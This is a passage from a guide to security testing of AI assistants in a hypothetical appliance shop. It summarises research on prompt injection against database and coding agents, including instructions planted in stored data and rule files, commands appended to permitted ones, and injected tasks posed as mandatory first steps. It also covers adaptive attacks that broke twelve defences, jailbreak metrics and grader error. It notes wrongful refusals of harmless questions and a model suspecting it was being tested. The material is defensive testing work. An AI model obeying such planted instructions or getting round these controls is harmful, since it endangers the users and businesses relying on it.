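2. **Record the account's permissions.** An engineer should export these from the database itself, for the account each path really uses. Wang and colleagues warn that many agents use one shared account with far more access than most of their users have. The tester then signs in with that account and runs the forbidden queries by hand. This takes a few minutes and tests the control even if the model would have refused to write the query.

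3. **Try direct requests.** A tester signed in as one customer asks for another's order, first plainly and then with a false identity or a fake record of earlier success. Other requests should try to change a record, combine several permitted totals and trigger a very slow query. The tester should revise each request after a refusal, since the Lisbon analysts succeeded where fixed prompts and an automated tool often didn't.

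4. **Plant instructions in stored data.** The tester puts an instruction in each field on the list, signs in as a different customer and asks an ordinary question that should fetch it. The log has to show that the application retrieved the planted text. Wang and colleagues found that false facts placed in descriptive fields often had no effect because the agents never read them. If the assistant didn't read the delivery note, the attempt says nothing about its resistance.

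5. **Judge the result from the database log and canary records.** The kettle order serves as the canary for reading. For writing, the tester adds a dummy customer and checks afterwards whether the email address has changed. Many databases don't log the text of queries by default, so someone has to switch this on first. If customers share an account, the application also has to add the customer's identity to each entry.

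6. **Ask a set of normal questions.** An assistant that can't find a customer's own order hasn't passed.

The chat reply is unreliable evidence of whether an attack worked. In the Lisbon email attack, the agent changed the address and gave the victim a normal answer. The fake transcript included a line stating that the table was gone, and the chatbot copied that line into its reply, so a tester can't tell from the reply whether the database ran the command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had the same problem with an attack that returned nothing visible to the user, so they counted successes from a server log.

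For each attempt, the tester should note whether the model wrote a forbidden query, whether the database ran it, and whether any data reached the user. If the model wrote 40 forbidden queries and the database rejected them all, the permissions worked, but the shop shouldn't rely on the model to avoid writing such queries. If the model wrote none, the attempts didn't test the permissions, so the only evidence about the permissions comes from the queries the tester ran by hand.

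### From the laboratory to a working system

The attacks succeeded in 22 of 23 combinations, but this doesn't show that 96% of all database assistants are vulnerable. Pedro and colleagues found their five products by searching the code-sharing site GitHub, and favoured popular ones in a field then very new. They ran the products locally, so the results can't show what protections companies had added to their own installations. Their job site gave its chatbot full control of the database, which a careful company wouldn't do. Pedro and colleagues say public reports of customers losing databases this way are rare, and suggest that limited disclosure is one reason.

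Some features of a working system make attacks harder. A few of the open-source products truncated long query results, which left less room for planted instructions. A company may also have staff who notice strange queries, or limits on how many questions one customer can ask. But a working assistant can also be easier to attack because it usually has more than two tables and more people writing to them. An attacker can also spend months on it, while the Lisbon analysts had three hours.

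Wang and colleagues came closer to normal conditions by testing two commercial services with their default access rules. They still used benchmark databases, and they couldn't measure how far each attack had spread because they couldn't see inside the services. The same attack could do more or less damage at another company, depending on whether BigQuery's agent has wider or narrower access there than it had in these tests.

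## Experiments on shell injection and code execution

The attacks on database assistants were limited to what the database account allowed, but an attacker who gets code to run can do whatever the application can do on its machine.

An attacker can get code or commands executed in two ways. In the first, the application passes model output to an interpreter, as the shop's assistant does with its chart scripts. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a catalogue of risks, gives the example of a website that solves maths problems by having a model write a program and then running it. A visitor could word a "problem" so that the program encrypts a connected database. In the second, an agent has a terminal tool, and an attacker prompts it to run a harmful command. The tool works as intended, so there may be no faulty code to fix.

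Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case that combines the two. A tool for running one cloud provider's command-line program also accepted a second command appended to the first. An instruction hidden in a code repository could make a coding assistant append one when a developer asked for a list of stored files. They took the case from a published security report and ran no command-execution tests of their own.

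### Tracing model output through a framework

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early systematic search for the first route. Remote code execution (RCE) means running code on someone else's machine over a network. The paper's tool, LLMSmith, starts from the functions that run text as code or launch a program. It finds the files that mention these functions, works out which other functions call them, and repeats the search for each caller until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. The resulting call chain might lead from "answer a question about this spreadsheet" to the line that executes the model's code.

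LLMSmith works backwards, so it doesn't have to analyse a whole framework. It found 51 chains in 11 Python frameworks in under a minute, while a general-purpose tool found 13 and timed out on three of the frameworks.

LLMSmith traces function calls but not the data passed through them, so the researchers checked each call chain by hand. They could make 44 of the 51 run code of their choice. In the other seven, LLMSmith had failed to distinguish two functions with the same name, an attacker couldn't influence the text, or the framework ran the code in isolation. The study lists 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed code execution, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17. In 11 of the 20, the framework ran the model's code without any check.

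### From frameworks to live applications

The researchers tested 51 public web applications, 24 with source code they had found on GitHub and 27 without, because a flaw in a framework doesn't prove that every application built on it is vulnerable.

The researchers tested each application in stages. After asking for a simple sum, they asked for three results that a model can't reliably work out without running code, such as the hash of a random string (a fixed-length value computed from the text). An application passed if it got two of the three right. This stage was needed because some applications made up convincing output. One "displayed" several lines of a file although it couldn't run code.

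The researchers next tried a harmless system command, such as listing the files in a folder. If that failed, they tried jailbreaks and ways around restrictions on the code. They then checked whether the machine could reach the internet and whether they could take lasting control of it.

The researchers achieved code execution on 16 applications and SQL injection on one more. Seven of the 16 code execution attacks needed no special technique, seven needed a jailbreak or similar manipulation of the model, and two needed a way around code restrictions. The researchers could take remote control of the server in 14 cases, with full administrator rights in four.

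The failed attacks on the other 34 applications don't show that those applications are secure. Thirteen were malfunctioning and ten couldn't run code at all. Three restricted what users could type, two ran the code in the user's own browser, and the attacks on the rest failed for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. The attacks succeeded on 17 of the 28 applications that worked and could run code. An assessor should ask for the same breakdown of failed attempts, because a careless report also counts an attack on a broken test system as "blocked".

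The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications with available source code and on 3 of the 27 without it. Source code helps an attacker, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because the researchers had picked the applications in the first group because they used a vulnerable function.

These success rates are out of date because the frameworks and models have changed, but the coding mistake is still common. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for LLM-related software and found code injection more often than any other weakness. It found no coding weakness specific to language models.

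### Reading the code and running it

In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used static analysis, which looks for flaws in code without running it, to guide live tests. Their tool, AgentFuzz, finds the sinks in an agent's code and has a model write a request likely to reach each one, using the names of the functions along the way as hints. AgentFuzz sends the request to the running agent, records which functions run, and rewords the request to get closer to the sink. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz adds a harmless payload, such as a command to print a number, and monitoring code at the sink detects whether the payload arrives.

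AgentFuzz examined 828 places where 20 popular open-source agents called a dangerous function. It reported 34 flaws in 14 of the agents, and all 34 were real. The researchers then replaced the harmless payloads with harmful ones and exploited every flaw, although 14 required manipulating the model and five required a way around code restrictions. This supports using harmless payloads as canaries, because even though a model may run a harmless command and refuse a harmful one, such refusals did not prevent the exploitation of any flaw found in these agents.

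To see what AgentFuzz had missed, the researchers reviewed 83 of the calls it had not flagged. Attackers couldn't influence 78 of them, and strict checks protected four. The last was vulnerable, but only to an attack that used two messages, because the agent stored the attacker's text during the first and executed it during the second. At that rate, the whole set would contain about ten missed flaws, but a sample this small is also compatible with around 50. The paper's description of AgentFuzz's recall as high is therefore optimistic.

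*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to static analysis but tracks data as well as calls. The tool treats every model reply as untrusted and follows it through the program to check whether it reaches any of 236 dangerous functions. A language model then discards paths that an attacker can't influence or that adequate checks block.

Of 35 known vulnerabilities, TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7. Most of TaintP2X's lead over LLMSmith comes from SQL injection and other classes that LLMSmith can't analyse. Of the 22 code injection flaws, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith 17. AgentFuzz could be applied to only 12 of the 35 cases, but it found one code injection flaw that both others missed.

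False alarms vary much more. TaintP2X's developers ran it on 4,772 open-source projects, and 78 of the 114 paths it reported were real. It flagged some safe ways of launching a program and missed checks that take effect only when the software runs. LLMSmith did well on frameworks, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that AgentFuzz was 33 times as precise on their 20 agents. AgentFuzz raised no false alarms, so only about 3% of LLMSmith's reports there can have been real. A static analysis report on an application is therefore a list of places to test, and anyone who counts its entries as vulnerabilities could overstate their number many times over.

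Static analysis can cover code that no tester's request reaches, and it doesn't need a working installation. However, it can fail to follow the code path when a program chooses a function at runtime. It also can't establish whether a sandbox will contain an attack or whether the model will write the harmful code. Live tests can check both, but only for the paths they reach, and they can miss delayed attacks. Static analysis adds less for an agent with a terminal, because a reviewer can find the terminal tool in minutes and the main uncertainty is whether an attacker can persuade the model to misuse it.

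### Coding agents with a terminal

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often coding editors follow attack instructions hidden in rule files. Developers often download these files, which tell a coding assistant how to name files or structure a program. The researchers hid instructions in five rule files, opened a matching project for each and asked the assistant to tidy up the code according to the rules. The 314 instructions came from a public library of security tests and covered 70 known attack techniques, such as searching for passwords and creating user accounts. The researchers removed words like "steal" from the descriptions and logged every command the assistant ran.

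When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. The table compares editors and models on one of them, a TypeScript project.

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
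| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable than Claude in Copilot, so a model's vulnerability rate in one editor doesn't apply to another.

An attack counted as a success if the assistant ran a command that matched the malicious instruction, even if it didn't complete the intended action. In a hand-checked sample, the automatic scoring was 99.1% accurate, and 89.6% of the successful attacks carried out the whole intended action. If that share also holds in the setting with the highest success rate, about 75% of all attacks attempted there achieved everything the attacker wanted.

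The conditions favoured the attacker in two ways. Both editors ran commands without asking for approval, which the researchers say is common practice, and the attack text was in a rule file, where developers expect the assistant to find instructions. The same text in a web page or a tool result might work less often. However, the researchers used plain language and ran each test only once, while a real attacker could refine a failed attempt. They tested the models in May 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports the same experiment, so it isn't evidence about newer models.

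The wording of the hidden instruction mattered far more than the developer's request. In a smaller test of 20 attacks, 15 to 19 succeeded, whatever task the developer set. When the researchers removed the heading that presented the instruction as a compulsory first step, successes fell to zero or one. A tester who tried only the weaker wording could have wrongly reported that the editor was safe.

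Refusal rates are a poor substitute for logs of the commands an agent runs, because an agent that doesn't refuse may still fail to do what the attacker wants. In *RedCodeAgent* (2025), adding prompt injection to risky coding tasks reduced the refusal rate from 18.5% to 13.5%, but the attack success rate stayed at about 54%.

*Breaking the Code* (2025) separates these outcomes by recording whether an agent agrees to a malicious request, whether it produces harmful code, and whether that code runs without errors. Attacks using a single request succeeded more than 70% of the time on several older models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B, and leaving out openly malicious words raised success rates further. The requests came from the user, so these results are about agents that agree to write malicious software and don't show how often an outsider could take over a developer's machine.

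### Testing the shop's scripts and tools

The shop should begin by listing its sinks, including terminal tools and add-ons from other companies. A reviewer searches the code for functions that run text or launch programs, then for two kinds of sink that are easier to overlook. Template engines, which fill in web pages and emails, can execute expressions in the text they receive. Some functions that rebuild stored objects can run code hidden in the data, a weakness that appeared 22 times in the 2026 study of security advisories. A data-flow tool can then trace model output to each sink, and the reviewer checks its reports by hand.

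For the live test, the tester plants a harmless instruction everywhere the model takes in outside text. For the chart assistant, these places are delivery notes and any files customers upload. If the shop's developers use a coding assistant, the tester also plants instructions in rule files, project documentation, a web page and the result of a test tool. Each instruction asks for an empty file with a different name, so the tester can trace any file that appears to the place where its instruction was planted.

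A second tester then makes an ordinary request. As in the database test, a failed attempt counts only if the log shows that the model received the planted text. The testers should try several wordings and positions, then make further requests in the same conversation and in a new one, because some attacks take effect only later. They should keep approval prompts as they are in normal use, then repeat the test without them to see how much the shop depends on a person to refuse harmful actions.

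Testers sometimes have to work with an imitation of a product. *QueryIPI* (2025) describes simulated versions of five coding agents, built from the products' own prompts and tool definitions because graphical interfaces are hard to automate. Its experiments also included attacks on real coding agents. The shop should also test the real product, since an imitation may lack its approval prompts and filters.

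No single kind of record detects every successful attack:

| Evidence | What it proves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Marker file | Code wrote to the disk | Code in a sandbox that can't write or deletes its files at once |
| Process log | A program started, under a certain account and with certain arguments | Code that runs inside an existing interpreter |
| Request arriving at the shop's own test server | Code or a tool reached the network | Code that ran with the network blocked |
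| Log at the sink | The text reached the interpreter | Sinks that nobody has listed |

The chat reply is no more reliable here than in the database tests. If the shop buys a hosted service and can't see its logs, asking for the hash of a random string is a reasonable first check, but a correct answer shows only that some code ran, possibly in a well-built sandbox.

The sandbox needs to be tested separately, without the model. An engineer runs scripts inside it that try to read a dummy file on the server, contact the test server and an internal address, use too much memory, and print a dummy password stored in the program's settings. Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker confined to a container can still steal the key the agent uses to pay for its model.

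The engineer should also leave a file in one customer's session and look for it from another's. Liu, Deng and colleagues used code execution to change local copies of applications, so that later users received the attacker's text or unknowingly handed over their own keys. Creating a new sandbox for each customer should prevent this, provided the sandbox can't write to the application's files.

### Where the controls failed

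The shop could avoid most of this by removing the interpreter. The model would choose a chart type and a date range, and fixed code would draw the chart. That wouldn't suit an assistant meant to write programs, so its developers have to combine several controls.

**Command allowlists** permit only certain programs. They fail if the software checks only the start of a command and a shell then runs the rest, as in the cloud tool that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe. They also fail when the permitted programs are enough for the attack. In the Cursor tests, the assistant looked for passwords with the same search and listing commands developers routinely use.

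Blocking the terminal altogether wasn't enough to prevent attacks either. Liu, Zhao and colleagues changed their instructions so that the assistant would write the command into a source file. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the file contained the malicious pattern, which would run the next time the developer started the program.

**Argument checks** work best when they accept very little. The four protected calls in the AgentFuzz sample had strict rules, such as allowing only numbers. Developers can also pass a program's name and its arguments separately, without a shell, so that an argument can't add a second shell command. This is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query. It doesn't help if the model also chooses the program, and some programs have options that run other programs.

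Lists of forbidden terms are much weaker. He and colleagues got past one that banned several functions for running code and opening files, because Python has other functions that open files. Another application checked that a file path began with the permitted folder before resolving the steps in the path that lead back up to a parent folder, so the model could write outside the permitted folder.

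**Sandboxes** vary widely in strength. One framework in the LLMSmith study restricted which Python functions the model's code could use, but the researchers escaped through features built into the language. They bypassed another framework's fix through a third-party library. Running each script in a separate container is stronger, but an earlier flaw in one project had let code escape by overwriting the container's configuration file.

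Running code in the customer's browser protects the server, but Liu, Deng and colleagues found that this approach was slow to start and supported fewer libraries. It also moves the risk to the customer, because an instruction planted by someone else would run in the customer's browser.

**Network limits** reduce the damage from a successful attack. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking all outgoing connections except to listed destinations, and blocking internal addresses in particular. This would have made it much harder to take remote control of the 14 servers in the LLMSmith study. It wouldn't have stopped the code from deleting local files, and stolen data can still leave in the assistant's reply or through a permitted site that accepts uploads.

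The effectiveness of **human approval** depends on what people see and when. Liu, Zhao and colleagues mention vulnerabilities in coding tools that let commands run before the first trust prompt appeared. Their source-file attack also avoids the prompt, because the developer runs the program as part of normal work. People stop reading frequent requests, so approval is more useful for a rare action with an obvious meaning, such as deleting a folder, than for forty commands an hour. The approval log can help an auditor tell which kind of request staff are handling. If they accepted 2,000 requests in a month and rejected none, the auditor should plant a harmless but clearly unnecessary command and see whether anyone stops it.

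## Experiments on subverting safety guidelines

In the database and shell tests, a log entry or a marker file usually showed whether an attack had worked. A jailbreak often produces no evidence except the model's reply, so the test result depends heavily on how the testers define a breach and who judges the replies.

### Turning a written rule into a success rate

Before counting breaches of the shop's ban on repair instructions, the testers have to define a prohibited outcome, such as a reply that gives at least one step for opening, rewiring or bypassing part of an appliance. They should also list borderline replies, for example the remark that most toasters open from below, and decide how to count them.

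In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, a position paper from the data company Scale AI, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) want every test objective to have a specific goal, a defined task and a metric. They expect that a yes or no will seldom be enough, and point to rubrics that grade the degree of harm. Under such a rubric, a remark about the toaster's base would score lower than a full guide to replacing the heating element. The shop would still have to choose the score at which a reply counts as a breach.

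Compliance with rules about actions is easier to grade than compliance with rules about content. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition with 44 scenarios, run by the security company Gray Swan AI. Each scenario had an agent, simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and detailed criteria for success. In one, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14, and the attacker had to get it to buy a gun. Software can check whether the assistant placed the order.

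Once the outcome is defined, the testers make their attempts and a grader (a person or a program) decides which ones reached it. The testers then divide the number of successes by a total, such as the number of attempts, to get the attack success rate. The choice of total can change the result a great deal. Participants in the Gray Swan competition made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. The published average is 12.7%, probably because the organisers divided by user sessions, which could each contain many attempts. Both figures are legitimate, but a supplier that wanted its model to look safer would quote the lower one.

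The number of attempts also depends on when the testers stop. Wang and colleagues give an extreme case. A tester who finds one jailbreak that works and stops reports a failure rate of 100%, while a tester who also tries 99 that fail reports 1%, although the model is equally vulnerable in both cases. An auditor should therefore look for the number of attempts, the stopping rule and how the testers chose their attacks before considering the percentage.

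### What each kind of test leaves out

The cheapest test is a fixed set of prompts that worked for attackers in the past. The shop can rerun them after every update to check whether an old weakness has come back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports how the company tested the model, describes regression tests of this kind.

Fixed test sets go out of date quickly. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two public collections of harmful requests from 2024, were once standard tests. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the StrongREJECT examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, handled safely. It has since retired two of its own prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always passed them. A high score on an old public set may only show that developers have trained their models on similar attacks.

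For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had attacker models write a new fixed set of prompts covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the style. The comparison with older models is less fair because the attackers had instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse.

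Automated tools can send far more attacks than a person can. NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak sends a model batches of mostly ready-made attacks and uses programs called detectors to judge the replies. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, lets testers build their own attacks. It can translate, rephrase or encode a prompt, or have one model hold a long conversation with another while a third scores the replies.

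Neither tool has the shop's policy built in. A scan may include thousands of attempts to get malware or insults, but no attempts to get a toaster repaired unless a tester adds them. A tester can also easily run these tools on the model alone, without the shop's system prompt, filters and tools. The shop should keep the tool's version number and settings with the results, because a newer version may contain different attacks.

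Human testers can follow up on a partial refusal, change their story or spend twenty messages building up a harmless context. Wang and colleagues consider such conversations a higher priority than single messages, since models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to jailbreaks spread over several messages. But human testers are expensive, their skills vary, and nobody can repeat their campaigns exactly. If a second team fails after the shop adds a filter, the filter may have worked or the second team may have been less skilled.

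Public competitions bring in more people than most companies could hire. Almost 2,000 took part in Gray Swan's, which ran for four weeks in the spring of 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. They had immediate feedback and could keep trying, whereas a real supplier might ban a customer for repeated suspicious messages. The prizes also rewarded speed and the number of successes, which encourages people to reuse an attack that works. OpenAI's o3 was added late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

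### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The clearest evidence about fixed tests comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of attacks or an automated attack not adapted to the defence.

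The researchers used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly proposes text, scores how close it came to the goal, and uses the most promising attempts to write the next ones. In one version, a language model rewrote earlier attempts. In another, the attacking model learned from its scores, with 32 sessions of five tries for each test case. A third used mathematical signals from inside the target model, but the researchers found this method unreliable and used it on only one defence.

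| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off part of the prompt so that the model can tell the user's task from outside text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction tuned against known attacks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
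| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector looks for attacks | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector looks for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
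| MELON | Runs the agent twice with different requests and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. An assessor who saw only those figures would have had no reason to doubt any of the three defenses.

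Many of the successful injections didn't look like attacks. One common approach presented the malicious task as a routine step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request, as Prompt Sandwiching does, helps little against this, because the agent treats the malicious task as part of that request. These injections are also hard for detectors to catch, because a sentence about an office procedure may be harmless in another document.

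The researchers also held a competition with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants in 100%. The 100% is a collective result, meaning that at least one person eventually succeeded in each case, so the comparison is between a single program and a crowd.

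The other figures also come from tests with a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing that would take. In the attacks on detectors, the search program had access to the detector's confidence score, which a customer of the shop couldn't see. A rate of 95% is also closer to the share of test cases in which the search eventually found a working attack than to the share of messages that worked. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove it is the best of them.

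Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, who may well be most of the people who would attack an appliance shop. But a vendor's near-zero rate should not be accepted as evidence about attackers who keep trying. In the researchers' view, the best a test of a defence can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and this is only meaningful if the testers tried hard.

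All 12 defences depend on how a model or a detector reacts to text, so the study isn't evidence against limiting permissions, as the restricted database account does.

### Attacks on agents in public competitions

Indirect attacks in the Gray Swan competition succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks in the chat. The difference was largest for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised payment, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. The two groups of scenarios weren't identical, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large enough to affect the shop's plans. If its testers only type messages into the chat window, they may miss the more dangerous attacks, which come through delivery notes and uploaded files.

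All 22 models broke their rules repeatedly. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single query caused a violation for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the rates are much higher than they would be for randomly selected attempts.

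Attacks often transferred from one model to another, especially from a resistant model to a less resistant one. One template, with little changed except the harmful task, succeeded on 58% of the behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. More capable models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed considerably in how often attacks succeeded, so the shop can't use a model's general benchmark scores to estimate its resistance.

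*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), also from Gray Swan, reports on a later competition with a harder goal. Attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

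Some of the fall from 27.1% to 3.2% may be progress, but the second competition used a stricter definition of success and different models and scenarios, and I calculated its rate per attempt rather than per session.

 The two figures can't be set side by side.

The second competition's organisers also published 95 attacks that worked against Qwen, a family of open Chinese models, but failed against every closed model. If the shop's testers practise on a free model to save money, they may collect attacks that don't work on the model the shop uses, and wrongly conclude that the shop's model is safe.

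### Success rates in the system cards of 2026

Developers now publish injection results with most major releases, but they allow different numbers of attempts.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 indirect injections selected by Gray Swan | 27.0% | At least one success in 15 attempts per scenario |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 8.5% | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own automated indirect injections | 0.21% | Average per query |
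| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive injections in coding tasks | 2.09% | 200 attempts per scenario |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The same | 0.41% | The same |

The Claude figures come from Digital Applied (2026), which summarizes the system card that Anthropic published in June. Readers need to check whether 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts. The second would be a much stronger result. In the same card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. These results can't be used to rank Claude against GPT-6 Astra because the tasks and attacks differ.

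The table lists two rates for GPT-6 Astra, 0.21% and 8.5%. They come from different attacks, and for the 8.5% figure, a scenario also counts as lost if any of 15 attempts succeeds, which raises the rate for the reason given under "What a passed test can prove". The larger figure is more useful for a shop whose attackers can try again.

Recording only the name of a model family, such as "GPT-6", isn't precise enough either, because models in the same family can differ in how well they resist attacks. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna, the version for free users, resisted 95.80%. If OpenAI used the same test for Astra, attacks succeeded about 20 times as often against Luna as against Astra.

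To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI supplements its fixed prompts with attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns. The model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measure is sensible because it shows how the model's resistance declines as attackers make more attempts. OpenAI runs these tests without the classifiers it uses in its products, so they measure only one layer of protection.

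Newer models don't always resist jailbreaks better. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's report from November that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse in its two latest models, after which the company adjusted what they refuse. It also relays that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of suspecting it was being tested than its predecessor did. A model that often suspects this may behave differently with real customers.

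### When the grader is wrong

Large tests need an automated grader, usually another language model, and its mistakes can make the result too high or too low. Suppose the shop collects 1,000 replies to attacks. Staff read them all and find 50 breaches, then compare their decisions with the grader's.

| | Grader: breach | Grader: no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: breach | 40 | 10 | 50 |
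| Staff: no breach | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The grader's labels match the staff's 95.2% of the time, but they give a success rate of 7.8% when the real rate is 5%. Almost half of the replies the grader flags are harmless, and it misses a fifth of the real breaches.

The grader's errors matter more as the assistant improves. If a repair reduced the real breach rate from 5% to 0.5%, or five breaches in 1,000 replies, the grader would catch about four of them and wrongly flag about 40 harmless replies, so the reported rate would be about 4.4%. The reported rate would fall by less than half even though breaches had become ten times rarer.

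The shop can correct for this if it knows how often the grader catches a real breach (here 80%) and how often it flags a harmless reply (here 4%):

real rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the first test, this gives (0.078 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.05, which is right. The correction only works while the two error rates stay the same. A new model may phrase its replies differently, which could make them harder to grade and change those rates.

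Adaptive attacks can make grading errors worse. Nasr and colleagues point out that the grader is also a model, so an attacking program that learns from its scores may learn to fool the grader instead of the target. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Graders also make errors in ordinary tests. When one version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader and the rest to a real decline.

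Appeals can introduce their own bias. In the 2025 competition, an automated judge made the first decision, and experts from the UK's AI Security Institute could review it on appeal. Participants had reason to appeal only when the judge rejected their attack, so the experts probably saw more of the judge's missed breaches than its false alarms.

The shop's staff can read every reply the grader flags and only a random sample of the rest, without being told which ones it flagged. The sample has to be fairly large. In the example, only 10 of the 922 unflagged replies are breaches, so a sample of 100 would contain none of them about a third of the time.

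### Refusals of harmless requests

As in the database test, the shop also needs questions that the assistant should answer. Here they should sound risky but be allowed, such as how to empty a crumb tray, how to descale a kettle or whether the guarantee covers a broken heating element. The report should show the share of these questions that the assistant wrongly refuses next to the attack success rate, and this share needs its own pass mark.

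If the assistant gets 5,000 harmless questions a week, refusing even 2% of them leaves up to 100 customers without an answer. Filters often cause these refusals. Nasr and colleagues found that the detectors in their study raised more false alarms than the other defences, and that making them strict enough to catch subtler attacks would cause many more.

OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both. When a supplier changes what its model refuses, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.2, the shop should repeat both the harmful and the legitimate questions, because a change that stops a jailbreak may also stop the assistant from answering legitimate questions, such as how to clean a toaster.

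### Whose rules should the test use?

Researchers disagree about whether to test models against general ethical principles or the rules of a particular product. Wang and colleagues argue that product rules should come first. They note that a model for novelists may need to write about crime in a way that would be unacceptable in a maths tutor for children. Much of what models refuse to say is also available in libraries, so the harm depends on who is asking and what the product lets them do. A test designed without a particular product in mind can't account for these differences, and it may miss dangers from tools, such as a payment function.

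Their paper also sets out the opposing view. A company can write a lax policy and follow it perfectly, so tests against that policy would find nothing wrong even if the product did real damage to society. On this view, researchers who care about such damage should choose a definition of harm, perhaps from an industry standard, and record how models violate it, whatever their developers intended.

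Wang and colleagues reply that definitions of harm depend on context and lack consensus, and that legal definitions and common beliefs may not hold up. Two teams with different values could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. But Wang and colleagues partly accept the objection, because they also want testers to look for harm that the product's rules don't mention.

The product's rules are the better starting point for an audit because auditors need criteria that two people can apply in much the same way, such as "the assistant must not give repair instructions." The objection still has force, since the shop's policy may not mention self-harm, which a customer could bring up in a conversation about kettles. Testers who get a troubling reply on a subject the policy omits should record it as a gap in the policy, not a breach. Leaving it out of the report would reward the shop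 for writing a short policy.

### What a supplier's result proves about the shop

Suppose the shop builds its assistant on GPT-6 Astra and gives its assessor OpenAI's system card. The card is good evidence that Astra resisted Gray Swan's injections better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which is a reason to choose Astra. But OpenAI also reports that injections still succeeded in 8.5% of cases, so the shop can't claim that the model will ignore instructions in delivery notes.

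OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, so the card isn't evidence of how a model handles questions about toasters. A model can firmly refuse to help with weapons and still explain how to remove a screw. Its training may have included nothing about this shop's objection to such advice.

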